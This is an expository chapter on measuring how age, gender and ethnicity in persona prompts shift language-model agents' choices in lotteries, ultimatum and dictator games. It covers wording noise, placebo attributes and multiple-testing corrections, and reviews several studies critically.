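The simplest measure is the difference between the groups' mean choices, such as 20 percentage points in acceptance or 80 cents in the amount offered. It is easy to compare with human data, but it is limited when one group's answers are already near the top or bottom of the scale. If 98% of simulated men accept a $5 offer, the rate for simulated women can be at most two points higher.

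A difference in *log odds* avoids this limit. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, used it to measure 57 attributes in open models. For a question $q$ with two possible answers A and B and a persona prompt $P$, they calculate

$$z(q,P) = \log p(A \mid q,P) - \log p(B \mid q,P)$$

The attribute effect is then

$$d = z(q,P_1) - z(q,P_2)$$

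where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are paired prompts. Moving from 50% to 60% for A adds 0.41 to $z$. Moving from 95% to 99% adds 1.65, because the chance of B has fallen to a fifth.

The temperature formula given earlier makes $z$ the gap between the two answers' scores divided by $T$, so doubling the temperature halves all effects without changing their relative sizes. In the earlier example, where Mr. Huang accepts with a probability of 55% and Ms. Huang with 45%, $d$ is a modest 0.4 at temperature 1. A fixed preference for the letter A cancels out of $d$ because it adds the same amount to both values of $z$. But the attribute may change the strength of that preference, so the researcher still has to swap the answer labels, as *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* did, and average the results.

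Log odds can exaggerate effects when probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. A move from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 2.3 to $z$ but changes only about one answer in 1,100. Such probabilities are common in tuned models. Llama-3.3-70B put more than 99.9% on a single answer in 88% of the cases that Lutz and colleagues examined. The difference in percentage points is therefore worth reporting as well. If the model's probabilities are not available, the researcher must estimate $z$ from counts, and a hundred acceptances out of a hundred would make that estimate infinite.

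Random profiles call for a regression, for example

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{woman}_i + \beta_2\,\text{age}_i + \beta_3\,\text{Black}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $y_i$ is agent $i$'s choice and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the attributes do not explain. The coefficient $\beta_1$ estimates how much women's choices differ from men's at the same age and ethnicity. With answers such as "accept" and "reject", a logistic regression gives the coefficients in log odds. An extra term for Black women shows whether gender has the same effect in both ethnic groups.

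### Sampling noise and wording noise

An effect means little until the researcher knows the *noise level*, the size of the differences that repetition, rewording or irrelevant details produce by themselves. Suppose the researcher writes $W$ versions of a pair and runs each version $R$ times. The difference between the woman's and the man's choice in run $r$ of wording $w$ is

$$d_{wr} = \delta + u_w + e_{wr}$$

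where $\delta$ is the effect averaged over all reasonable wordings, $u_w$ is the amount by which this wording raises or lowers it, and $e_{wr}$ is the luck of one run. If $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of $u_w$ and $e_{wr}$, the average of all runs has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_u^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{WR}}$$

More repeats reduce only the second term. The table shows the result in percentage points for an offer that about half of the agents accept, assuming that the effect varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points.

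| Wordings | Runs of each | Error from sampling | Error from wording | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

A hundred thousand runs of one wording are less informative than a thousand runs split evenly across ten wordings. Using several wordings also makes it possible to estimate wording noise and sampling noise separately. The variance of the effect across wordings is, on average, $\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2/R$, where the first term is wording noise and the second is sampling noise. If the effects of ten wordings have a variance of 75 (in squared percentage points) and sampling accounts for 50 of it, the remaining 25 is wording noise, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

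*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) traces this problem to the psychologist Herbert Clark, who described the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* in 1973. Suppose an experimenter picks some nouns and verbs and tests many people to find out whether they do a task better with nouns than with verbs. Her result may be very precise and still hold only for the words she picked. In a test of simulated agents, repeated runs correspond to her participants, and wordings correspond to her words.

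Repeating the same prompt may add almost nothing with a tuned model, which often gives the same answer every time. Across 100 calls, Jang and colleagues got much more varied answers by changing the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the persona in the prompt. Changing the temperature and similar settings had less than a fifth of that effect. A thousand identical answers have no sampling error, so a significance test that accounts only for variation between repeats will make even a tiny difference look certain.

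Researchers need to measure the effect of prompt wording in each experiment because it varies widely. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), three paraphrases of the same demographic persona changed DeepSeek V3.2's score by 1.3 points in one replicated study and by 13.3 in another. *Stable Personas* (2026) attributes about 90% of the variation in its ratings to the persona and less than 1% to the wording of the prompt. But those ratings measured how strongly the assigned persona came through, so the prompt largely contained the answer. A prompt that says "You are a woman" does not specify whether to accept $3, so its wording can affect the answer more.

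How to measure wording noise also depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses the standard deviation of the answers for both kinds of noise, calculating sampling noise from ten runs of one prompt and wording noise from 30 versions of it at temperature zero. For an attribute effect, the relevant figure is the standard deviation of the difference within pairs, because a wording that makes simulated women and men more generous by the same amount changes their answers but not the difference between them.

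*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) gives an unusually complete breakdown of this noise. Priest took complaints about American financial firms and had two models rewrite each one in 36 styles, such as that of an older, college-educated writer. A decision model called Jev then assigned probabilities to three possible remedies. On average, scoring the same text twice shifted about 2% of the probability among the remedies, and reversing the answer options shifted 6%. Two paraphrases in the same style differed by 9.1%, and two in different styles by 9.2%. Style effects that appeared in both models' rewrites accounted for only 1.6% of the variation among versions of the same complaint. Most of the rest came from which model did the rewriting and from the particular paraphrase.

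Yet across 1,000 complaints, writing in an older, college-educated or higher-class style led to slightly more generous remedies, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. A test with enough wordings can detect an effect far smaller than the noise in any single wording.

The order of the facts in a profile can also change the model's answers. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the profiles of 200 respondents and shuffled the demographic and ideological details 100 times, without changing any words or facts. On 13 of 30 policy questions, the highest and lowest of the 100 estimates of public support differed by at least ten percentage points. Estimated support for allowing abortion in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%.

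These ranges are wider than the typical difference between two orders, because the gap between the highest and lowest of 100 results is usually about five times their standard deviation. On most of the questions the standard deviation was around two points, so two orders picked at random would typically differ by two or three points. Some of that difference may be ordinary sampling noise, and the test used only one of the 18 models, an old one. Still, two or three points is as large as many of the group differences researchers hope to find.

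The breakdown by Shor and colleagues, again for GPT-3.5-Turbo, only partly supports their further conclusion that the models do badly on rare groups such as Black Republicans. The average error was 27 percentage points for Black Republicans, 29 for white Republicans and 17 for white Democrats, so it depended more on party than on how rare the group was. But the model identified the majority position of Black Republicans on only half of the questions, compared with 83% for white Republicans. The survey had only 121 Black Republicans, so the human figures for this group are also uncertain by several points.

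*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt wordings as interchangeable, and so suitable for averaging, only if they measure the same thing. It recommends repeating the analysis for each model and temperature, because more runs of one model don't show how another would answer. Names should likewise be analyzed separately from labels. Ten ways of writing the label "You are a woman" can go into one average, but the name "Ms. Huang" tests something else.

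The wordings also have to differ enough from one another. In Lutz and colleagues' data, using a surname instead of a label reduced the spread between groups in stereotyped words by 3 to 11 words, depending on the model, while a second phrasing of each format made no significant difference. Testing ten nearly synonymous wordings would therefore understate the noise. Even with varied wordings, the result may not hold for prompts unlike any of them, and tests for effects learned in training have the same problem.

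### Placebo attributes

A *placebo attribute* is a persona detail that should not affect the choice, such as a favourite colour. The researcher changes it in the same way as gender or age and counts any effect as noise.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models 27 sets of questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics, law and history. Some prompts added one of twelve names, and others added one of six favourite colours. The models ran at temperature zero, which rules out sampling noise. These irrelevant details changed accuracy significantly in 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model and the detail. In the worst cases, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

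Some of these drops would occur by chance, because each task's score comes from the worst-performing name or colour. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues also ran a regression on all the results and found a significant average loss from irrelevant personas. They measured correct answers, not choices, so their results cannot serve as the noise level for a lottery or an ultimatum game, but the figures do show that nobody can assume that level is zero.

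A good placebo has the same length, form and position as the real attribute and no connection with the choice. Names are unsuitable when the study is about gender or ethnicity. Favourite colours are doubtful in a study of risk, since Ren and colleagues found that models link bold colours with boldness. An odd or even house number is probably safer. Several placebos are better than one. If gender mattered no more than 19 different placebos, it would have the largest effect by chance in only one experiment in 20.

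Placebos also show how much of a change comes from simply adding text. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) adds underlying attitudes to demographic personas to make the correlations between a simulated person's answers more realistic. The error in those correlations fell from 2.51 to about 1.7. With a placebo of hobbies and daily routines instead, it fell only to 2.10. The attitudes helped, but irrelevant details produced about half of the improvement.

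### Counting the tests

A study of lottery choices might estimate how much each agent dislikes risk, how much it dislikes losses, and how strongly it distorts probabilities. With these three parameters, three models and ten attributes, there are $3 \times 3 \times 10 = 90$ coefficients to test. If none of the attributes has any effect, an average of $90 \times 0.05 = 4.5$ coefficients will still be significant at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{90}$, or 99%, and seven or more will occur about one time in six. If a paper reports only the four or five significant coefficients, they could therefore all be due to chance.

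Weeber and colleagues tested at the stricter 1% level, where 24 tests produce at least one false alarm about 21% of the time. The single significant result they found for names in the system prompt may well be chance, but the 20 they found for explicit labels are too many to put down to chance.

The figure of 4.5 is also correct only if the test uses the right noise level. In the first row of the table, which has a thousand runs of one wording, the true error is 5.5 points. If the test includes only sampling noise, the estimated error is 2.2 points, and any effect above 4.4 points counts as significant. An attribute with no average effect would then appear significant 42% of the time. Ninety such coefficients would give about 38 false discoveries instead of 4 or 5, and correcting for the number of tests would not make up for using only one wording.

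Once the noise level is right, the simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so a coefficient needs a p-value below $0.05/90 \approx 0.0006$. That makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses many real effects. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than $0.05 \times k/90$, where $k$ is its position in the list, and accepts that result and all those before it. On average, at most 5% of the accepted results should be false.

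Priest used this correction and a second safeguard. He explored the data on 2,000 complaints, wrote down his hypotheses, and then tested them once on 1,000 complaints that no model had yet rewritten or scored. Nine of the 12 predicted differences between styles held up. This kind of check is easy with simulated agents, since a fresh sample requires only more computing time.

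## Risk-taking and sharing when the agent is given an age, gender or ethnicity

In many economic experiments, women take somewhat fewer risks than men, and older people take fewer than younger ones. Researchers often judge simulated groups against these two findings, but neither holds everywhere. *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) summarises eight studies of real people. Women were more averse to risks and losses in a Dutch study, and gender also mattered in a German one, but a Danish study and an Indian one found no gender difference.

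Gender differences in risk-taking also depend on the setting. *Price risk aversion vs payoff risk aversion* (2025) reviews an experiment in which women avoided unknown probabilities more than men did when choosing investments, but not when choosing insurance. In another experiment, from 1999, women did not generally make less risky financial choices than men. *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Europeans aged 50 and over in which declining memory and numeracy explained part of the increase in caution with age. A persona that gives only an age leaves the model to infer the person's memory and numeracy.

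### Estimating risk attitudes from lists of lotteries

Jia and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all now several generations old. They gave each model three lists of lotteries 300 times without a persona, and then again with personas.

In the first list, option A offers a 30% chance of $20 and a 70% chance of $5, which is $9.50 on average. Option B offers a 10% chance of a large prize and a 90% chance of $2. The large prize rises from $34 in row 1 to $850 in row 14, and the agent names the last row in which it prefers A. Someone who looks only at averages would choose A through row 7, where the prize is $75, and B from row 8, where it is $92, because B's average is higher than A's once the prize exceeds $77.

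An agent that switches later may dislike risk, or it may treat a 10% chance as if it were smaller. The second list uses large probabilities (90% and 70%) to separate these explanations. The third list adds possible losses.

From the three switching points, Jia and colleagues estimated three parameters. Two of them describe how much an amount of money $x$ is worth to the agent:

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{1-\sigma} & \text{if } x>0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{1-\sigma} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

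The parameter $\sigma$ measures *risk aversion*. An agent with $\sigma = 0$ values a 50% chance of $100 at $50. An agent with $\sigma = 0.48$, the average in the human sample that Jia and colleagues use for comparison, values it at about $26. A negative $\sigma$ means that the agent seeks risk. The parameter $\lambda$ measures *loss aversion*, and a value of 2 means that a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size.

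The third parameter, $\alpha$, describes *probability weighting*. The agent treats a probability $p$ as if it were

$$w(p)=e^{-(-\ln p)^{\alpha}}$$

An agent with $\alpha=1$ weights probabilities at their actual values. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the agent overweights small probabilities, as most people do. At the human average of 0.69, a 10% chance counts as about 17%. GPT-4 Turbo without a persona had an $\alpha$ of 1.18, so a 10% chance counted as only 7%.

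A lottery that pays $x$ with probability $p$ and a smaller gain $y$ otherwise is worth $v(y)+w(p)\,(v(x)-v(y))$ to the agent. The table gives the average estimates without a persona and with randomly assigned personas.

| | $\sigma$, no persona | $\sigma$, persona | $\alpha$, no persona | $\alpha$, persona | $\lambda$, no persona | $\lambda$, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.26 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 1.46 |
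| Claude 3 Opus | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 6.32 | 2.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.22 | 2.33 | 2.72 |
| Human sample | 0.48 | | 0.69 | | 3.47 | |

Adding a persona made GPT-4 Turbo much less risk-averse and Gemini much more risk-averse. The wording of the persona prompt may have contributed, because it instructed the model to consider the risk preferences of a person with these characteristics. This strongly encourages the model to apply whatever it associates with the group.

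Jia and colleagues also report that without a persona $\sigma$ was above zero in every run, so all three models were averse to risk. The permitted answers favoured this result. Agents had to give a number from 1 to 13 for the first two lists, so they had to choose A in row 1. In row 1 of the second list, both options are worth $19.50 on average and A is much safer. A risk-seeking agent that took probabilities at face value would choose B there, but the prompt didn't allow that answer.

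### Two puzzles and 198 coefficients

Jia and colleagues then ran regressions to see which attributes went with which parameter values. In GPT-4 Turbo, female agents had a $\sigma$ 0.037 lower than male agents, so they were less averse to risk, the opposite of what studies of humans usually find. The effect is small. In the regression's reference group, a 50% chance of $100 is worth about $38 to male agents and $40 to female agents. The persona itself had lowered $\sigma$ by 0.34, about nine times as much. In the other two models, gender had no significant effect on risk aversion, though Claude's female agents overweighted small probabilities slightly more than its male agents.

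Age had no significant effect on risk aversion in any of the three models, but Claude's agents overweighted small probabilities more if they were under 25 or over 55 than if they were in between. Agents under 25 were less loss-averse in Claude but more loss-averse in Gemini.

A second regression added ethnicity, disability, sexual orientation, religion and politics. Claude's African, Asian and Hispanic agents appeared less averse to losses than its white agents. Its disabled agents were slightly more averse to risk, and GPT-4 Turbo's disabled agents overweighted small probabilities more than its non-disabled agents did. The clearest results were for sexual orientation. Claude's homosexual, bisexual and asexual agents had a higher $\sigma$ than its heterosexual ones, by 0.044 to 0.057. Jia and colleagues know of no such difference among real people, but the one study they cite for this is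 about testosterone and financial risk. They suggest that either the human studies are flawed, because representative samples of minorities are hard to recruit, or the model has misunderstood these groups.

Some of these effects could be due to chance. The first regression has 81 coefficients (nine attributes, three models and three parameters), and the second has 117. At the 5% level, about ten of these 198 coefficients would be significant even if no attribute mattered. Jia and colleagues mark 31 as significant and report no correction for multiple testing.

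A coefficient normally has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the stated 5% level. Judging by the printed figures, 11 of the 19 marked coefficients in the second regression fall short, including all three ethnic differences in Claude's loss aversion, at 1.7 to 1.9 standard errors. That leaves 20 of the 31 marked coefficients significant, about twice as many as chance would produce.

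When the significance threshold is divided by 198, the number of coefficients tested, a coefficient has to be about 3.7 standard errors from zero to be significant. Three still are, all in Claude: agents over 55 distort probabilities more, agents without a high-school education are less averse to risk, and asexual agents are more averse to it. The gender effect in GPT-4 Turbo is only 2.2 standard errors from zero. Testing 198 coefficients would easily produce an effect like that by chance, so the result for women may not need an explanation. The standard errors also leave out variation from prompt wording, because all agents received the same prompt template.

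The puzzling results for sexual minorities are harder to dismiss. All three effects are comparisons with the same heterosexual agents, so if those agents happened to take unusually large risks, all three would be too large. Even so, the effect for asexual agents is about four standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck.

Claude may associate disadvantage with caution. That would also explain why its disabled agents were more cautious. The coefficients for its African, Asian and Hispanic agents are in the same direction, although none is clearly different from zero. But agents with little education, who are also disadvantaged, took more risk. A direct test would vary only sexual orientation, using many wordings, and then describe the same agents as secure and well accepted. If the extra caution came from an association with disadvantage, it should shrink when the agents are described this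 way.

### Joseph, Kelly and the neutral prompt

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) isolated gender more strictly, using a neutral prompt and two gendered personas, Joseph (he/him) and Kelly (she/her). Google's Gemma-7B played the ultimatum game, and Qwen-2.5-32B chose between gambles and certain payments. Each situation was repeated 100 times.

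For the ultimatum game, they used a model of *inequity aversion* that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. A player who gets $x_i$ while the other gets $x_j$ has a satisfaction of

$$U_i=\begin{cases}x_i-a\,(x_j-x_i) & \text{if } x_i<x_j\\ x_i-b\,(x_i-x_j) & \text{if } x_i\ge x_j\end{cases}$$

Here $a$ measures how much the player dislikes having less than the other, and $b$ how much the player dislikes having more. (Corazzini and colleagues call them $\alpha$ and $\beta$.) Typical human values are 0.6 to 1.0 for $a$ and 0.2 to 0.3 for $b$. Suppose a responder with an $a$ of 0.8 is offered $2 out of $10. Accepting gives a utility of $2-0.8\times 6=-2.8$, while rejecting gives zero, so the responder rejects. Proposers with a $b$ below 0.5 prefer to keep as much of the money as the responder will accept, while those with a $b$ above 0.5 prefer an equal split.

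Gemma's estimates were 0.45 for $a$ and 0.54 for $b$, the reverse of the human order. The estimate for $b$ fits Gemma's nearly equal offers. But an $a$ of 0.45 implies rejecting any offer below 24% of the pot, and Gemma accepted almost every positive offer. The small pots may have pushed this estimate up, since pots ranged from 2 to 10 units and the smallest positive offer in a pot of 3 is a third.

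Gender had little effect on offers, which averaged between 46% and 48% of the pot in every pairing of male and female players. Offers for a given pot typically varied by 6 to 8 percentage points between repetitions, much more than the difference between pairings. Gender also had little effect on the minimum that responders would accept, which averaged 1.52 units for male responders and 1.46 for female responders.

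In the gambles, giving the model a persona changed the estimates, but the persona's gender made practically no difference. Loss aversion was 1.54 under the neutral prompt and 0.80 for both Joseph and Kelly, against a human benchmark of 2.25. A value below 1 means that losses count less than gains. Risk aversion for gains ($\sigma$ above) was −0.06 under the neutral prompt and −0.09 for both personas, both close to risk-neutral.

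However, the size of the change in loss aversion is doubtful. The three parameters that describe losses were exactly 0.800, 0.600 and 0.700 for both personas. Such round values, identical for two separate sets of answers, suggest that the fitting procedure stopped at preset limits or never moved from its starting values.

Corazzini and colleagues conclude that gender matters more in social situations such as bargaining than in abstract gambles. But each game used a different model, so the contrast could equally reflect a difference between Gemma and Qwen. The gender effect in the bargaining game was also tiny.

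### The same personas in three tasks

*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) provides stronger evidence that the task matters. The study used the same 400 personas, half of them women, in three tasks with two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

In the first task, the model classified each person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Llama classified 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men as risk-averse, and OLMo classified 90% and 16%. In the second task, the model answered as the person and divided $10 between a fund of American shares and a government bond. Llama put $6.33 into shares when answering as a man and $5.11 as a woman, while OLMo put in $7.13 as a man and $6.50 as a woman. In the third task, the agents compared gambles with lists of certain payments, and the estimated parameters did not differ significantly by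 gender in either model.

The results for age were similar. Llama classified 34% of people aged 20 to 30 as risk-loving and 12% of those aged 50 to 60. The younger group invested $6.51 in shares and the older group $4.31. Age made no significant difference in the gambles.

The male and female personas were not matched on other traits. Another language model had written a biography of about 125 words for each person, including job, hobbies and politics, and it may have given the women more cautious lives. That could explain part of the gap between men and women in the first two tasks, but not why the gap vanished in the third, which used the same biographies.

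Liu and colleagues think the models handled simple tasks but could not apply a persona to complicated ones. The estimates partly support this. In the gambles, Llama's agents sought risk and gave losses about half the weight of gains, which is very unlike most people. A model that handles gambles this badly may have made little use of the persona.

However, the models probably did not do well on the first task. Liu and colleagues count the result as a success because women are generally more risk-averse in human studies. But some of these studies find no gender difference, and a gap of 70 percentage points looks much more like a stereotype than like a population in which men's and women's risk preferences overlap widely. Liu and colleagues then used labels produced this way to train models to follow their personas in complicated choices. If the labels exaggerate the gap, this training would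 carry the exaggeration into the new choices.

Larger models answered an investor questionnaire clearly differently depending on the age they were given. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) used a questionnaire from the American broker Charles Schwab, in which a higher score means more tolerance for risk. Each model answered it 100 times for each age group.

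| Age of agent | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | 29.9 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| 30s | 27.0 | 24.0 | 20.3 |
| 40s | 23.3 | 22.0 | 21.0 |
| 50s | 19.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |

GPT-4o scored 11.4 when the prompt called the agent risk-averse and 39.0 when it called the agent risk-seeking, so a thirty-year difference in the agent's age changed the score by more than a third of that range. Wealth changed the score even more, from 13.2 for agents with below-average wealth to 29.6 for those with above-average wealth.

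The models' risk-taking scores fall with age, as in most human studies, but possibly for a different reason. Financial advisers commonly recommend taking less risk as retirement approaches, and a model that repeats this advice would produce falling scores regardless of what 50-year-olds really do. The score also measures more than attitude, since two of its five questions are about what the person knows about investing and which investments they own.

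### Real profiles from 74 countries

The simulated Global Preference Survey allows a better comparison with humans, because each persona had the age, gender, country and self-rated cognitive ability of a real respondent. The agents chose between certain payments and a 50% chance of a larger one, and rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The study used seven models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, the newest of which was Gemini 2.5 Flash. It ran GPT-4o mini twice, in local languages and in English, for a total of eight simulated surveys.

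A simulated difference counted as matching the human one if it was significant and had the same sign, or if neither was significant. By this standard, the gender difference in risk-taking matched in all eight surveys and the age difference in seven. For altruism (willingness to give to good causes), the gender difference matched in seven surveys, but the age difference in only two.

The standard does not test the size of a difference, so a model that exaggerates one tenfold still passes. The survey measures risk-taking with both choices about gambles and a self-rating, so the match does not show whether the models would have been right on the gambles alone.

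The models had learned how groups differ on average, but the simulated answers also held little information about individuals beyond their demographics. When a simulated respondent's risk-taking was one unit higher, the real respondent's was on average 0.21 units higher. After adjustment for age, gender and cognitive ability, this difference fell to 0.03 units.

### Sharing money

In *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025), language models playing the dictator game mostly split the money equally. Real people give away about 28% on average, according to a review of many experiments that the paper cites. The simulated players had no age, gender or ethnicity, so these results are a baseline for judging the effect of adding those attributes. Qwen 2.5 7B was more often selfish, while Grok, Gemini and Llama frequently gave away more than half. DeepSeek and Claude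 hardly departed from an equal split, whatever the wording, currency or amount.

Other models' answers shifted with small changes in wording. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin". In such a model, the effect of wording could easily hide a gender difference or be mistaken for one. If a model always gives half, its answers have no variation that gender could explain.

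In Ma's 2024 study *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, GPT-4o and nine open models from four families each played 10,000 dictator games. For each game, the program randomly chose the agent's age, gender, race, education, marital status, income and occupation, along with a personality type and the details of the game. For example, half of the possible instructions also allowed the dictator to take money from the other player.

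In Ma's study, female agents gave more than male agents in the largest and smallest Llama 3.1 models, but the middle-sized one showed no significant difference. Richer agents gave more in the Gemma and Llama models and less in the Phi and Qwen models. GPT-4o reproduced none of the human patterns for the demographic attributes that Ma compared. Ma suggests that efforts to remove bias during development may have made the large models more neutral than people are, which would fit GPT-4o but not the largest Llama model, where gender still made a difference.

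The smallest models also add noise through arithmetic errors. Only 5% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B contained amounts that added up, compared with 96% for GPT-4o. A gender coefficient from a model that cannot do the subtraction means very little. Most of the models also got the distribution of gifts wrong, giving either nothing or half in nearly all cases. When people play the dictator game, about 36% give nothing, 17% give half and 5% give everything, while the rest are spread over the amounts in between.

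*Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied agents who spent money on themselves and could choose the price. It used the profiles of 522 Koreans in their thirties, with 65 details about each, and asked three models what these people would pay for an art exhibition and a concert. It then compared how each detail affected payment in the real and simulated data. When the models had to rely on their own earlier answers, they got the direction of the effect right for 55% to 66% of the details, only somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing. This rose to 72% to 86% when the prompt included the real person's earlier answers. Even then, the models got all of a person's answers right less than 5% of the time.

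### Hong Kong, Sydney, Dhaka and Nanjing

Few of these studies vary ethnicity, and none gives a clear result for it. Ma included race only as a control variable. The closest substitute is a comparison of cities by Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*. They simulated 1,307 real participants in lottery experiments from each participant's age, gender, education, income, city and country. They measured risk aversion with the function

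$$U(x)=\frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

where $r$ plays the same role as $\sigma$ did above, but without any distortion of probabilities.

| | Participants | Real $r$ | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o made everyone too cautious. A coin toss that pays either $0.50 or $20 pays $10.25 on average. It is worth about $7.30 to someone with the real Sydney value of $r$, but about $1.70 with GPT-4o's value and $5.60 with o1-mini's. Song and colleagues conclude that both models are generally more risk-averse than people, although in their figures for Hong Kong, o1-mini's agents were less risk-averse than the real participants.

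GPT-4o ranked the four cities in the right order, but that order may come from the lotteries, which were not the same in every city. The fairest comparison is between Sydney and Hong Kong, which had the same nine lotteries with all amounts multiplied by 100 in Hong Kong. (Multiplying every amount by the same number does not change the choices that this function predicts.) Real participants in Hong Kong had an $r$ 0.35 higher than those in Sydney. The difference was 0.23 for GPT-4o and −0.13 for o1-mini, which has the wrong sign. GPT-4o was closer to the real difference, although its values were further from the real ones than o1-mini's in both cities.

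Even this difference is not purely cultural. The Sydney sample was 80% male with an average age of 29, and the Hong Kong sample was 45% male with an average age of 41. The Dhaka participants were all male taxi drivers, so they do not represent Bangladeshis in general.

The language of the prompt also changed the results. When the Nanjing prompts were in Chinese instead of English, GPT-4o's $r$ rose from 0.36 to 0.95, further from the real 0.13. The increase is larger than the real gap between Sydney and Hong Kong. Song and colleagues suspect this happened because the models learned mainly from English text. Researchers who simulate each country in its own language may mistake an effect of the language for a difference between populations.

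### Where the signs agree

The table sets the results for age, gender and ethnicity side by side.

| Attribute | Task | Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Classifying people | Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B | Women risk-averse 70 to 74 points more often |
| Gender | Shares or bonds | Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B | Women invest $0.63 to $1.22 less of $10 |
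| Gender | Survey on risk | Simulated Global Preference Survey | Seven models | Matches the human survey |
| Gender | Lotteries | Jia and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Women slightly less risk-averse, possibly by chance |
| Gender | Lotteries | Jia and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference in risk aversion |
| Gender | Gambles | Liu and colleagues, Corazzini and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, Qwen 2.5 32B | No clear difference |
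| Gender | Ultimatum game | Corazzini and colleagues | Gemma 7B | Offers within 2 points of each other |
| Gender | Dictator game | Ma | Ten models | Differs from model to model |
| Age | Investor questionnaire | Cho and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B | Older agents more cautious |
| Age | Shares or bonds | Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B | Oldest agents invest least |
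| Age | Lotteries and gambles | Jia and colleagues, Liu and colleagues | Five models | No clear difference in risk aversion |
| Ethnicity | Lotteries | Jia and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus | Minorities less loss-averse, but not significantly |

Simulated women and older people are more cautious in every comparison based on risk attitudes or investments. When the agents work through lists of gambles, these differences mostly disappear, except for the small reversed effect in GPT-4 Turbo. The differences in sharing have no consistent direction.

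One explanation is that words such as "risk-averse" and "investor" lead a model to draw on text that describes women and old people as careful, while a list of amounts and probabilities leads it to draw on text about calculation. On this view, the large gaps are learned associations that appear only with the right wording. Alternatively, the models may be too weak to combine a persona with a difficult calculation. That is plausible for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but less so for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which were among the best models of their time. To test the two explanations, a researcher could give a current model paired personas and the same set of gambles, described as investments in one version and as bare numbers in the other. The arithmetic would be equally hard in both, so a gender gap that appeared only in the investment version would have to come from the wording.

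When the cue is strong, newer models seem unlikely to respond more like people than older ones do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studied a game about a race to develop AI, in which players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe moves. Real players chose the unsafe move 49% to 62% of the time, almost regardless of how willing they had been to take risks in an earlier test. Models given a risk attitude in the prompt changed their play sharply to fit it. The study concludes that models treat such a persona as an instruction, but cautions that the human and model figures come from different experiments. If a model infers "cautious" from "a 70-year-old woman", the inferred trait may then affect its choices far more than caution affects a real woman's.

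The choice of model can matter more than any attribute. In the same game, GPT-5-nano made the unsafe move 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time, and the Gemini models 73% to 83%. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) likewise argues that models have stable risk attitudes, which differ between developers and generations. A model's risk attitude largely cancels out when comparing groups simulated by the same model, but not if the simulated women come from one model and the men from another, or if the developer updates the model during the experiment.

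## How agents treat other people according to their attributes

Studies often use "bias" for both representation, which is how a language model represents a group, and discrimination, which is how a simulated person treats members of that group. If a model plays Ms. Huang in the ultimatum game and accepts $3, the result concerns how the model represents women. If the model plays Mr. Wagner instead, and he offers Ms. Huang less than he would offer a man, the result concerns how a simulated man treats women.

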